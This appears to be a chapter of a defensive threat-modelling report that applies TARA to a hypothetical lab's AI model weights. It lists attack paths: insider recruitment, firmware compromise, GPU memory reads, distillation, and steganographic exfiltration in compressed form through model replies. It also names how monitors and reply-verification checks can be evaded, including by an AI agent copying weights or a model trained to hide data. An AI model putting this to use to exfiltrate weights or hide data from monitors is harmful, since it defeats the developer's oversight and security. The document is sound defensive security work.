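None of these cases is a theft of a complete set of model weights, and most of the AI-specific ones are demonstrations. Each case shows that an attack is possible against some organisation, which is enough to put that attack on Larkfield's list. Microsoft exposed 38 TB, enough to hold 19 copies of Larkfield's finished weights, so the size of the weights alone does not prevent accidental exposure.

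In July 2026 RAND published a list of 44 vectors for a different asset, the know-how behind AI models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the nine categories and marked six vectors as new and specific to know-how. Compared by name, however, fourteen entries are new and eight from the 2024 list are missing, including password guessing and imitation of a model from its outputs. The four categories that cover ordinary computer intrusion have 10 entries, down from 15, while nontrivial access to data or networks has nine, up from three, mostly because of surveillance vectors. Larkfield should keep the 2024 list for its weights. Neither list has an entry for an AI agent that copies weights out without an outsider's help, so the team adds that cause itself.

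### Stolen credentials

The team joins these vectors into paths and writes down what must be true at each stage. For an outsider with a stolen login, the chain is:

1. The attacker gets a working login for someone who can read a checkpoint. RAND cites a phishing service, at $400 a month, that defeats common two-step logins. Physical security keys resist this much better.
2. Larkfield accepts the login from an unfamiliar machine, or the attacker works through the employee's own computer.
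3. The account can read a complete set of weights, or leads to another account that can.
4. The attacker has a way out. The rule requiring two approvals blocks a direct transfer from the store to the outside, but not a copy to a cluster machine and a second transfer from there.
5. Nobody stops the transfer before it finishes.

Larkfield is most likely to detect the attack at the second transfer, when the file passes through the gateway. Only four outside addresses ever receive files this large from Larkfield: the serving regions, the backup site and the testing company. A transfer of 2 TB to a fifth address should stand out. Strange logins and checkpoint loads are less noticeable, because staff travel and replace their phones, and researchers load checkpoints every day.

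The transfer also has to stand out in the log quickly. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, 2 TB takes about 27 minutes, so an analyst who reads the log the next morning will learn of the theft only after it is complete. Larkfield's cap on outgoing data applies to the serving regions and does not slow this transfer.

### A trusted insider

If the attacker is instead an administrator who manages the gateway, she does not need to steal a login and can change the rules that would detect an outsider.

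Unless an employee acts on her own, an attacker must first win her cooperation. RAND explains that this is easier than people assume, because a recruiter need not admit to working for a foreign service. The recruiter may pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive. A recruiter may also ask for one small, improper favour and then threaten to report it.

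She then needs read access, which she can grant herself, and a way to get the checkpoint out. She could exempt one address from the gateway's logging and send the checkpoint there, or she could carry it out on a disk. A single large hard disk holds a 14 TB checkpoint, and a 2 TB drive fits in a pocket. Assumption A2 covers traffic through the gateway but not disks carried out of the building. For the theft to succeed, her colleagues must also not question her actions until she has left.

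Larkfield is most likely to catch her when she changes a permission or a gateway rule, because such changes are rare and should match a written request. By the time of the transfer, she may have switched off the alarm. This works only if the changes are logged to a system she cannot edit and somebody else reads the log. If she already has read access and uses a portable drive, she has no rule to change, and Larkfield's best chance is to notice the drive when she connects it.

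### A compromised firmware supplier

Firmware is the software built into a device, such as a storage controller or a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs most of the computation in training. It runs beneath the operating system, where ordinary security tools can detect little. Encrypting checkpoints on disk does not remove the risk from compromised firmware, because GPUs usually need the weights in unencrypted form.

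The SolarWinds attack is the best-documented model for this path, although the company supplied ordinary software. Rodriguez and Harris relay Nevo's account, in which attackers believed to be Russian intelligence used the company's update mechanism to install hidden access at 18,000 customers, then chose more than 200 for further attack. The malware stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting outside servers for instructions. People directed every intrusion by hand, and the attackers were not caught for about 14 months.

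Against Larkfield, a similar operation would need all of the following:

1. The attacker controls an update, or a component, from one of Larkfield's suppliers.
2. Larkfield installs it on a machine that handles readable weights.
3. The malicious code survives Larkfield's checks. A valid signature is little help if the attacker controls the supplier's own update process.
4. The code receives instructions from outside, or carries everything it needs.
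5. It can collect the weights and send them past the gateway, or pass them to a machine that can.

The evidence for the first step is weaker for hardware than for software. RAND's hardware examples include alleged Chinese tampering with servers and newly found flaws in firmware from the manufacturer Gigabyte, but neither is a confirmed theft by this route. Nevo said in 2024 that GPU firmware was usually unaudited, which makes a hidden change easier to miss.

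Larkfield is most likely to notice the attack at the fourth step, when the device first contacts an outside address. A storage controller has no ordinary reason to do that, so even a small message is suspicious. The 14-month compromise of SolarWinds' customers shows that even this best chance of detection may be poor. Code that needs no outside instructions would remove it.

### What an unfinished model is worth

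On each path, the thief must also choose which file to steal. The released model's weights are the better target for a thief who wants a working chatbot. A checkpoint from early in training is less capable and, because it has not yet been fine-tuned, follows instructions poorly. At 14 TB, it is also seven times as large.

A checkpoint of a model that Larkfield has not yet released can be worth more to a thief, because no customer can buy it. A checkpoint saved before fine-tuning has no trained refusals to remove, may lack the secret phrase that Larkfield could use to recognise a stolen copy, and suits a developer that wants to do its own fine-tuning.

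The optimizer state adds less than its size suggests. Larkfield trains with Adam, a common algorithm that keeps two running averages for each weight. One average, *m*, tracks the gradient, which indicates how a small change in the weight would affect the model's error. The other, *v*, tracks the square of the gradient. In simplified form, each step is:

new weight = old weight − step size × *m* / √*v*

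The division makes the steps smaller for weights whose gradients have recently been large. The two averages take 4 bytes each, or 8 of the checkpoint's 14 bytes per parameter.

With this state, a thief can resume training almost where Larkfield stopped. Without it, the thief must restart the averages, which may disturb training for a while but usually wastes only a small part of a long run. A thief who can process the file before sending it can therefore discard the averages and the master weights, 12 TB in all, and keep most of the value. Larkfield should not count on the full checkpoint's larger size for protection, and an alarm set to catch 14 TB transfers would miss the theft. Either way, the thief needs data, training code and a large cluster to continue training.

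### Know-how

A thief could also learn how Larkfield builds its models and use that knowledge to train a different one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

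The same training recipe may exist in code, a planning document, a chat message and the memories of everyone who worked on it, so Larkfield cannot secure it as a single file. Larkfield can keep weights off laptops, but researchers can hardly work if their ideas have to stay off laptops too. The most valuable ideas are not necessarily the hardest to steal. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism, the idea at the centre of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

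Stolen know-how is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs computing power, data and engineers. A rival with all three could find the know-how more valuable, since one good technique can improve every later model, while stolen weights go out of date.

Larkfield could block every path to its checkpoints and still lose much of its technical lead through secrets its researchers know, which limits what an analysis centred on weights can establish. Larkfield can't count the copies of a technical secret because nobody can list every conversation, and a departing researcher still knows it after Larkfield closes her accounts. Watching for large transfers doesn't help either, since the secret may fit in one sentence.

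Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle, dividing the work so that few people know a complete method. This hinders research more than restricting access to a file does, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The evidence for the approach is expert judgement from 20 participants, ten of them remote, who gave yes-or-no ratings that the researchers converted to a five-point scale. Larkfield lists know-how as a separate asset, records who knows each important method, and does not assume that protecting the weights also protects the know-how.

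### Four candidate paths

The team adds four paths to the register. As before, an attacker needs every prerequisite listed.

| Path | Adversary | Prerequisites | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5. Stolen login | Any outsider, from a lone hacker to a foreign intelligence service | The login works; the account can reach a full copy; a cluster machine can send it out; nobody stops the transfer in time | A thief can run and alter the model |
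| P6. Trusted insider | An administrator acting alone or for someone else | She can read a copy or grant herself access; she can change the gateway or remove a disk; no colleague intervenes in time | The same, or an unreleased model |
| P7. Malicious firmware | A foreign intelligence service | The attacker controls a supplier's product; Larkfield installs it where readable weights pass; the code avoids detection; it has a way out | The same, possibly repeated with later models |
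| P8. Less protected copy | An outsider who enters the backup site or testing company, or anyone with an ordinary cluster account, including an AI agent | A usable copy exists outside the store; the attacker finds it; weaker controls let the attacker read and remove it | The same, perhaps with no record at Larkfield |

P8 exposes a weakness in assumption A5, that AI agents hold no credentials for the checkpoint store. An agent without credentials could still read a copy that a researcher left in shared cluster storage. The team keeps A5 and adds A7, that weights are stored only in the places it has counted. The storage lead is responsible for A7 and searches the cluster each week for files large enough to contain a model, including compressed files. For the backup site and the testing company, she has to rely on their written reports.

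P6 leads to assumption A8, which is that nobody can take a disk containing weights out of a data centre without the removal being recorded. The data-centre manager is responsible for this assumption, and one disk found missing at a stock count would disprove it.

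## Attack paths to serving infrastructure

Larkfield's count of weight copies covered only files, and it listed the serving regions as one place where six engineers can read the weights. While the service runs, the weights also sit unencrypted in GPU memory. One copy fills a group of 16 GPUs, and Larkfield runs 50 groups in each of its two regions, so 100 copies are in use at any time on machines it rents.

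*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains why a model in service is also an easier target than one in training. Weights in training keep changing and stay on a few closely managed clusters. A released model's weights stay the same through millions of requests, so an adversary can steal them in parts at different times and the parts will still fit together. Popular models also end up in many places. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post, infers from the regions where Anthropic's Claude is on sale that its weights are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Anyone with an account can also send requests to the machines that hold a released model's weights, but no machine in Larkfield's training cluster is exposed in this way.

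### A flaw in the serving software

The serving program has to process whatever customers send, and it depends on outside packages that change often. An attacker who finds a flaw in the program might send a request that makes the machine run the attacker's code. The flaws in Vertex AI, and those that Wiz found on three other platforms, show that experienced companies make such mistakes. An attacker could also plant a flaw in one of those packages. Jain and colleagues give the example of XZ Utils, a common compression package in which someone hid a backdoor.

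Once inside, the attacker can read the weights as easily as the serving program can. Getting them out is harder, because each region is limited to sending out 50 GB a day. But an attacker who controls the machine also controls its replies, and could use steganography to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text sent to accounts the attacker has opened.

The same attacker could alter what customers receive without changing the weights, for example by rewriting replies on their way out. Larkfield's hash check would still pass because the weight file would be unchanged.

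### The cloud operator, other tenants and technicians

Some adversaries can attack Larkfield without entering its software. The cloud provider's administrators control the hardware it runs on, and other customers may share a network with it. Jain and colleagues describe TunnelS, an attack in which a non-serving machine reads GPU memory over PCIe, the link between a GPU and its server, while the link is idle. The attacker needs a modified driver but runs nothing on the victim's machine and does not interrupt the service.

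In their tests, copying 48 GB this way took about 45 seconds. Each of Larkfield's GPUs holds 125 GB of weights, so someone who could read all 16 GPUs in a group at once, each at that speed, would have a full copy in about two minutes. Another tenant would first have to break the provider's isolation between customers, but an administrator might not have to.

A technician could instead attach a device to the link and record what passes. Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, an earlier study that reconstructed neural networks exactly from such recordings. They had no recording device, so they simulated the traffic and repeated the result on a small classifier. A large model would take more work. The weights cross the link only when a machine loads them, so the technician would have to install the device before a restart, and would have to either fit a device to each of the 16 GPUs or move one device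 between them.

The limit on outgoing data does little against these adversaries. In a rented region, the provider owns the network equipment that enforces the limit, and its administrators could change the limit or send the data by another route. A technician can also carry a recording out of the building without using the network.

### What ordinary queries can take

An adversary can also learn about a model by using it as a customer would. This can allow partial extraction or distillation, but neither produces a copy of the weights.

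In partial extraction, the adversary calculates some of the weights from the model's replies. Researchers have recovered the exact final layer of commercial models this way, according to RAND's list of precedents. If Larkfield's model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and represents each token with 16,000 numbers, its final layer has 3.2 billion parameters, or about 0.3 per cent of the total. That is too little to run the model, but it reveals something about the architecture. The probabilities attached to replies make the calculation much easier, so returning fewer of them, or adding a little noise to them, is an effective defence, though it makes them less useful to customers.

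In distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic complained of, the adversary trains a new model to imitate the target model's replies. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) write in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that models made this way typically perform significantly worse than the original. The adversary also needs a model to train and the computing power to train it. But the loss can still be large if the imitation is good enough to sell.

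A cap on outgoing data cannot prevent distillation, because distillation uses the replies that the service is meant to send. A billion tokens of replies are about 5 GB, a tenth of what one region may send in a day. An attacker could collect them over 100 days with 1,000 accounts, each receiving 10,000 tokens a day, which is unremarkable for a business customer. *AI Security Priorities* suggests withholding the model's reasoning and watching for suspicious patterns of queries, but considers the problem unsolved for many uses. Larkfield can make distillation slower and more expensive, for instance by checking who its customers are.

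### Limits on outgoing data

Stealing the weights requires moving far more data than any customer needs. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its weights. These limit how fast data can leave and can block unusual flows. Anthropic did not give the rate, but it said that setting the limits had the added benefit of making it find out what data was leaving its systems.

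Suppose Larkfield's monitoring would miss an unexplained flow of up to 1 GB a day. At that rate, a thief would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy out 2 TB of weights. Compressing the weights tenfold first would reduce this to 200 days. The table gives the number of days for one region at this and three other rates.

| Amount to move | Whole allowance, 50 GB a day | A tenth of it, 5 GB a day | 1 GB a day | 0.25 GB a day |
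|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB, uncompressed | 40 | 400 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.2 TB, compressed tenfold | 4 | 40 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.02 TB, compressed a hundredfold | Under half a day | 4 | 20 | 80 |

The 5 GB column is based on an estimate by Brown and colleagues that a thief could hide data in up to a tenth of normal text. The 0.25 GB column applies if Larkfield also checks its replies with the method described below.

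Delaying a theft helps partly because the model loses value in the meantime. If a released model is only about half a year ahead of the free alternatives, as AISI's comparison suggested, and takes 200 days to steal, it may be little better than a free one by the time the thief has it. This is less true of a model that Larkfield is still using in secret, but such a model should not be in the serving regions.

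Delay also gives Larkfield more chances to notice the theft. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief has a 14 per cent chance of finishing a 2,000-day theft and an 82 per cent chance of finishing a 200-day one. Raising the daily chance of detection to 1 per cent cuts the thief's chance of finishing the 200-day theft to 13 per cent. Tenfold better detection roughly cancels out tenfold compression, so a low cap gives little protection if nobody investigates the traffic beneath it.

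### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies compress models to run them cheaply, which limits how much they can discard. A thief can discard more by accepting a slow recovery and repairing some of the damage with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much difference this makes using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Compression from 16 bits per parameter | MMLU score (%) |
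|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 56.5 |
| | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 70.5 |
| | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The larger model did worse, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training (50 million tokens against a billion). Even a billion tokens is about 0.014 per cent of Qwen2's original training data, so the repair takes little compute compared with training a new model.

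Brown and colleagues claim 16- to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", which is a stronger claim than these scores support. The exam may also overstate how well the compressed models perform. At 14-fold compression, the smaller model lost under two points on MMLU, but its perplexity on ordinary web text rose by about half. For Llama-3-70B, they report that 160-fold compression barely changed the weights, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked. Larger models seemed easier to compress by that measure. Larkfield plans for tenfold compression and treats a hundredfold as unproven, though nobody has published a test on a trillion-parameter model that would rule it out.

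To see what compression means for a theft, Brown and colleagues calculate its duration as follows:

days = (model size × fraction left after compression) ÷ (daily output per account × number of accounts × share of output that can hide data)

One estimate of weight theft through hidden data in a model's responses assumes a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, compression to 1/32 of its size, and a thief who controls 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 per cent of the service's daily users. It also assumes that each account receives ten pages of text a day, a tenth of which can carry hidden data. Under these assumptions, compression shortens the theft from 6,000 days to about 188. With an assumed 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection, it raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent.

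Most of the inputs favour the thief. The assumed compression is slightly beyond anything the paper tested for accuracy. The chance of detection is also assumed to stay the same however active the thief is, although 200,000 fake accounts would be hard to run discreetly, as the paper acknowledges. The type of output matters at least as much as compression. If each user also receives one image a day, the theft with compression takes under four days, and with half an hour of speech as well it takes about four and a half hours.

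Larkfield sells only text, which helps. If it adds speech, it should generate the audio on separate machines, as Brown and colleagues recommend, and tightly limit how much data the machines holding the weights can send them. The limit also has to cover a whole region, because a cap on each machine would let a thief take a small piece of the weights from each one.

They tried three changes to the model itself. Training it to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces taken on different days would not fit together, failed in principle because a thief could undo most of the rearrangement. A hidden watermark recording where and when a copy was in use took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training. The watermark cannot stop a theft, but Larkfield could use it to identify which region a stolen copy came from.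 They did not test it against attempts to remove it.

### Checking and shrinking the replies

Simple filters can block replies full of numbers or gibberish, but a careful thief would hide the data in fluent text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a stricter check. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, request and seed, a second run should produce nearly the same reply. The check works like this:

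1. The gateway between the serving machines and the customers logs every request, reply and seed.
2. A separate, trusted machine picks replies at random and recalculates what the model should have produced.
3. It flags tokens that an honest run would have been very unlikely to choose.

Small rounding differences between runs mean that some legitimate tokens do not match, and a thief can hide data only among differences of that size. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the share of output a thief could use to under 0.5 per cent. If the service sent out 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. For Larkfield, 0.5 per cent of 50 GB is the 0.25 GB in the last column of the earlier table.

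The check would also reveal an attacker who rewrote replies, which the hash check cannot do. It should be practical to run, since recalculating a finished reply is typically three to ten times faster than generating it. The false alarm rate is unclear, because the paper gives it as under 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. Larkfield could perhaps investigate the alarms at the lower rate but not at the higher one. The method assumes that the attacker cannot alter the log, predict which replies will be checked or send data out by another route. It would not detect a model trained to hide data in its replies, because the second run would hide the same data.

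Larkfield could also lower the cap by compressing legitimate replies. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed replies to about 3 or 4 per cent of their size by asking the model for a shorter version and then encoding it with a language model. At that ratio, 50 GB of daily traffic becomes less than 2 GB. However, the customer gets a shorter answer, and a machine outside the protected network has to run a model to decode it.

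The same researchers had a small model ask a large one ten yes-or-no questions, then correct its own work using only the answers. On arithmetic word problems, the small model fixed 23 per cent of the answers that it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. It fixed 19 per cent when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from reconsidering its work, and the method is far from replacing normal replies.

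### Protecting the weights in memory

Larkfield has to protect the weights while they are in use to defend against the cloud operator and the technician. Confidential computing does this with a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The chip first produces an attestation, a signed statement of the software it is running. Larkfield would release the key to its encrypted weights only if the attestation matched software it had approved. The hardware then encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU and blocks outside requests to read the GPU's memory.

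Refusing access to the weights is weaker protection than encrypting them. According to Jain and colleagues, the weights remain readable in memory on current NVIDIA GPUs, so an adversary who bypassed the access control with a physical probe or altered firmware could copy them. The protection also covers only the vendor's own system. Traffic between racks is not automatically protected, and one unprotected machine in a group is enough to expose the model. Code running inside the protected area can still read everything, so a flaw in Larkfield's own serving program remains as dangerous as before.

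Jain and colleagues cite a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20 per cent from other studies. If capacity fell by the same proportion, Larkfield would need 11 to 25 per cent more machines. Jain and colleagues write that most models run without this protection. Chip makers and cloud companies already sell it, and *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring it into production. It also describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, partly because there is no common standard for checking attestations from different chips.

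Jain and colleagues built CloakLM, software that scatters the weights around GPU memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. It also loads the layers in random order and fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic. The researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of an unprotected model from copied memory in about eight hours, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time when CloakLM was running. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

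CloakLM did not measurably slow replies. It added 9 seconds to loading an 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds to loading a 30-billion-parameter one, and each reshuffle of the memory took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. But the researchers tested it only against attacks designed before it existed. The values in memory are still the real weights, and an intelligence service would have months to reassemble them, not eight hours. CloakLM also does not protect against someone who controls the serving machine and can look up where each piece is. Jain and colleagues say they want to make theft harder, not impossible.

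*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more radical solution called a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computation itself, with no operating system and no command for reading the weights out. An attacker who took over the serving software could then only ask for replies, as a customer does. The target is a slowdown of less than 10 per cent, but this is untested because nobody has built the module. Firms estimate that tamper resistance against leading states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years away. Larkfield's model would also need either a very large module or a secure way to join several.

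| Defence | Paths it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | The cloud operator, physical access, distillation | Deployed, though Anthropic called its version preliminary |
| Rerunning replies | The cloud operator, physical access, distillation | Prototype |
| Confidential computing | Flaws in the serving software, stolen logins, distillation | On sale, with work under way to use it for frontier models |
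| CloakLM | Flaws in the serving software, stolen logins, distillation | Prototype |
| Secure weight module | Distillation | Proposal |

### Four candidate paths

The last four entries in the register follow. An attacker again needs every prerequisite.

| Path | Adversary | Prerequisites | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P9. Flaw in the serving software | A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service | A request or package lets the attacker run code; the code can read the weights; the data fits under the outgoing limit; nobody notices for as long as the transfer takes | A thief can run and alter the model |
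| P10. Access beneath the software | A cloud administrator, another tenant or a technician, alone or for a state | A1 is false, or someone taps the hardware; the attacker collects every piece of the model; the data leaves by a route Larkfield does not control | The same, probably with no record at Larkfield |
| P11. Stolen serving login | Any outsider | The login works, as in P5; it belongs to someone who can read the serving copy; the attacker can raise the outgoing limit or wait; nobody intervenes in time | The same |
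| P12. Distillation | A rival developer, with or without state support | The rival can open enough accounts; Larkfield does not block them in time; the rival has a model and the computing power to train it | A rival can sell an imitation, but does not have the weights |

P11 begins like P5 but avoids two of the obstacles. The rule requiring two approvals covers transfers out of the checkpoint store, and the serving copy has already left it. The training cluster's gateway, where Larkfield hoped to notice a 2 TB transfer, does not carry traffic from the serving regions. Only the outgoing limit remains, so the team adds assumption A9, that no serving engineer's account can change it. Each month the network lead, who is responsible for A9, tries to raise the limit from such an account. If the attempt succeeds, a thief with one stolen login could do the same and take the weights in hours.

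## Eliminating implausible attack paths

Larkfield's register now holds twelve attack paths, P1 to P12. The next step in TARA is to remove any that could not lead to a loss the analysis covers. This is quick, but mistakes are hard to notice because a removed path has no score for a colleague to question.

### Why elimination comes before scoring

One reason to eliminate implausible attack paths is to save labour. MITRE's *Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA) Training Workshop* (2020) describes a catalogue of over 400 attack vectors and warns that evaluating more than 25 in a single assessment is difficult. It budgets about 13 staff-weeks for the whole assessment, including one week to identify plausible vectors and one to score them. A team may therefore have to eliminate more than nine-tenths of the catalogue in a week. MITRE's *Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA)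 Overview* (2013) treats scoring as optional, for use when the list holds more attacks than the team has time or money to address, so a team that cuts the list far enough may not need to score it.

The other reason is accuracy. An impossible or duplicate attack would inflate the column totals in TARA's threat matrix and make an asset look more exposed than it is.

The team scores an attack that is possible but unlikely instead of eliminating it. If it scores low, they can defer it or accept it as residual risk, and either decision is visible.

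### TARA's rules

Wynn and colleagues gave two grounds for removing an attack in 2011, and Wynn named a third in 2014:

- **Missing prerequisite.** The attack needs something that the system lacks. Nobody can attack an SQL database (a common kind) in a system without one.
- **Assumed control.** The team takes it that the system has certain protections, and the attack would not work against them.
- **Duplicate.** Another entry already covers the attack.

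A path also goes if it leads only to a loss outside the scope that the team set at the start.

The first two grounds overlap. Wynn and colleagues list weak passwords as a prerequisite for brute-force password guessing, so a company with a strict password policy could call this prerequisite missing. But the policy is a control, and one administrator who ignores it restores the prerequisite. Larkfield therefore counts a prerequisite as missing only if the attack needs something that does not exist, and treats anything that depends on a rule or setting as an assumed control.

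### MITRE's worked example

Wynn and colleagues tried the method on two commercial products, a network switch and a gateway that carries telephone calls over a data network. They took 25 techniques from MITRE's public catalogue of attack patterns and checked each one against the products' documentation. They removed seven for both products:

| Technique | Why it went |
|---|---|
| XQuery injection | No sign that either product uses XML, the data format it attacks |
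| SQL injection through SOAP | No sign of the web services it attacks |
| Subverting code signing | No code signing to subvert |
| Forced integer overflow (entering a number too large for the software) | The software checks its input, or presumably does |
| Predicting session credentials | No sign that the switch's are predictable, or that the gateway uses session cookies |
| Disguising the character that ends a piece of text | No sign that either product accepts other ways of writing it |
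| Hiding commands in Unicode text | No sign that either product accepts Unicode |

They then combined two related web techniques, request smuggling and request splitting, into one entry, which left 17 to score.

The assessors eliminated six of the seven attacks because something each attack needed seemed to be missing. Their evidence was mostly that the documentation did not mention it, which is weak evidence because manufacturers do not document everything. They eliminated the seventh, integer overflow, because they assumed a control would prevent it. The gateway's documentation gave permitted ranges for many numbers, and they thought it reasonable to expect the software to enforce them. They were working from documents and did not test this by entering a number outside the range.

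A missing prerequisite can rule out one attack and make another easier, as in the code-signing entry. Code signing lets a device check that an update comes from its maker. Without it, an attacker has no check to subvert but can install a malicious update more easily. Malicious software download stayed on the list and later received the highest score.

The example also contains a mistake. The assessors ruled out simple script injection for the switch because it attacks the computers of people who connect to the switch, but they still scored it for the switch in their matrix and chose countermeasures for it. This did little harm because it put an excluded attack back into the assessment. If they had dropped an attack they meant to keep, the mistake would have been much harder to spot.

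### Two assumptions about security features

The 2011 and 2014 versions of TARA differ on assumed controls. Wynn and colleagues had in mind US defence systems, which went through certification to verify that they had the required controls, including hardened settings from published guides. An assessor could assume that a certified system had those settings and remove the attacks they would block.

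Three years later, Wynn had the team assume "minimal effectiveness of system security features" when modelling the system. He treated these features as part of the attack surface because the most capable states might exploit them. Under this assumption, a hardened setting does not justify eliminating an attack path.

As early as 2011, Wynn and colleagues cited an Air Force advisory board's view that no control is foolproof. Larkfield lacks certification, which can show that a control is installed but not necessarily that it would stop a particular attacker.

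The 2014 assumption is the better starting point for weight security, but if no control can remove a path, the list stays long and the team spends time scoring attacks that its defences would probably stop. Wynn and colleagues suggest a way to account for those defences without deleting any paths. They keep existing controls "on the books" until the countermeasure step, where the team checks whether each one does enough. If Larkfield used a control to eliminate a path, it would never check whether that control was enough to stop the attack.

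### Matching the assumption to the adversary

The right assumption depends on who is attacking, so Larkfield applies a different rule to each kind of adversary:

| Adversary | Can a control rule out the attack? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hackers (OC1 and OC2) | Yes, if Larkfield has tested it recently | Physical security keys stop someone who has only guessed a password |
| Criminal groups and industrial spies (OC3) | Rarely, since they have months to look for a way round it | Security keys do not stop a group that takes over an engineer's computer |
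| Employees and contractors (OC3) | Not if the person could switch it off | The gateway's alarm does not rule out P6, the trusted insider |
| Foreign intelligence services (OC4) | No | The cloud provider's promises do not rule out P10, access beneath the software |

The 2011 rule is reasonable for the first row because the controls are ordinary. In its study of know-how, RAND wrote that the measures at its lower security levels align with practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". The test is needed because this is uncertain. AI also makes the first row less reliable, since a lone hacker with a capable model may belong in the second.

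For OC4, Larkfield removes a path only if the adversary could not supply what is missing. MITRE's workshop points out that a compromised target can become the entry point for another attack. A recruited administrator can open a new network route, so the lack of one is not a good reason to remove a path. The workshop also advises that the most plausible scenarios tend to use the most accessible entry points and the least movement inside the network. That is sensible when modelling criminals who want a quick result, but it would have counted against the SolarWinds attack and could lead Larkfield to drop P7, malicious firmware.

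OC5 remains outside the analysis. Thiergart and colleagues claim only that a system meeting their draft standard "could plausibly thwart" an OC5 operation.

Most paths are open to several adversaries, so a control that stops one of them rarely justifies removing the whole path. Larkfield removes only that adversary from the path's entry. It can start from RAND's 2024 study. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, RAND estimated how feasible each of the study's 38 attack vectors was for different categories of attacker. The estimates predate the recent jump in AI's hacking skills, so they are more useful for adding an adversary to a path than for removing one.

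A developer may also not know what a foreign intelligence service can do. TARA's catalogue drew on both classified and public reports, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. Never having heard of anyone carrying out a particular OC4 attack is therefore a poor reason for Larkfield to remove it.

### How elimination fails

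A missing prerequisite rules out an attack path only if it stays missing for as long as the attacker is willing to wait. Suppose Larkfield took its fine-tuning data and grading code offline between training runs. In a month without a run, no training job could read them, so P4, the malicious software package that steals them, would lack a prerequisite. But an attacker could install the package during that month and wait for the next run to restore access. The SolarWinds malware waited about two weeks after installation before acting.

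In MITRE's 2013 overview, defence programmes repeat the assessment at four stages, from first concept to operation. That is often enough for an aircraft, but not for Larkfield's cluster, which changes every week.

A team that removes an attack path because of an untested control is treating that control as certain to work. If the team is only 90 per cent sure that the control works, and the attack would succeed 30 per cent of the time without it, removing the path means ignoring a 3 per cent chance of losing the weights. It also takes away the team's main reason to test the control, which may not work at all.

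**Several unlikely attack paths can together pose a substantial risk.** Suppose a team removes eight paths, one at a time, because each has only a 5 per cent chance of success over the next year. Each removal looks reasonable by itself. But if the paths are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent, and the scores omit all of that risk.

Attack paths are seldom independent, because they often rely on the same control. If eight paths each have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds can range from 5 per cent, if they all succeed or fail together, to 40 per cent, if no two can succeed in the same year.

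A more realistic case lies between them. Suppose all eight paths have to pass one monitored gateway, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the monitoring has failed without anyone noticing. Each path succeeds 32 per cent of the time if it has failed and 2 per cent of the time if it has not, which still averages 5 per cent. The chance of at least one success is then:

0.1 × (1 − 0.68⁸) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.98⁸) ≈ 23 per cent

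The dependence reduces the total from 34 to 23 per cent but concentrates the risk. The chance of a theft is about 15 per cent when monitoring works and about 95 per cent when it doesn't. A team that looked at the eight paths separately would see only small risks and miss the assumption behind most of them. These percentages are invented, but the effect does not depend on the exact figures.

Threat modellers often select threats by how likely they seem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to map "the most likely and consequential threat models", and infers that the company chooses its focus by multiplying probability by severity. This is a sound way to decide what to work on first, but it becomes a problem when nobody adds up the risk from the threats that were left out.

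### Recording each removal

The remedy is to make every removal easy to reverse. For each one, Larkfield records the reason, the evidence, the person responsible and the event that would bring the path back. The event matters most, because evidence goes out of date and people rarely reread closed entries unprompted. It should be something a person or a program will notice without looking for it, such as a new contract or a changed permission, rather than a vague condition like "if circumstances change".

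Developers do not always provide for this. The same review scored one company 0 per cent on feeding the results of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, back into its risk modelling. The company's published framework did not mention that such findings would lead to further modelling, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company does so in practice.

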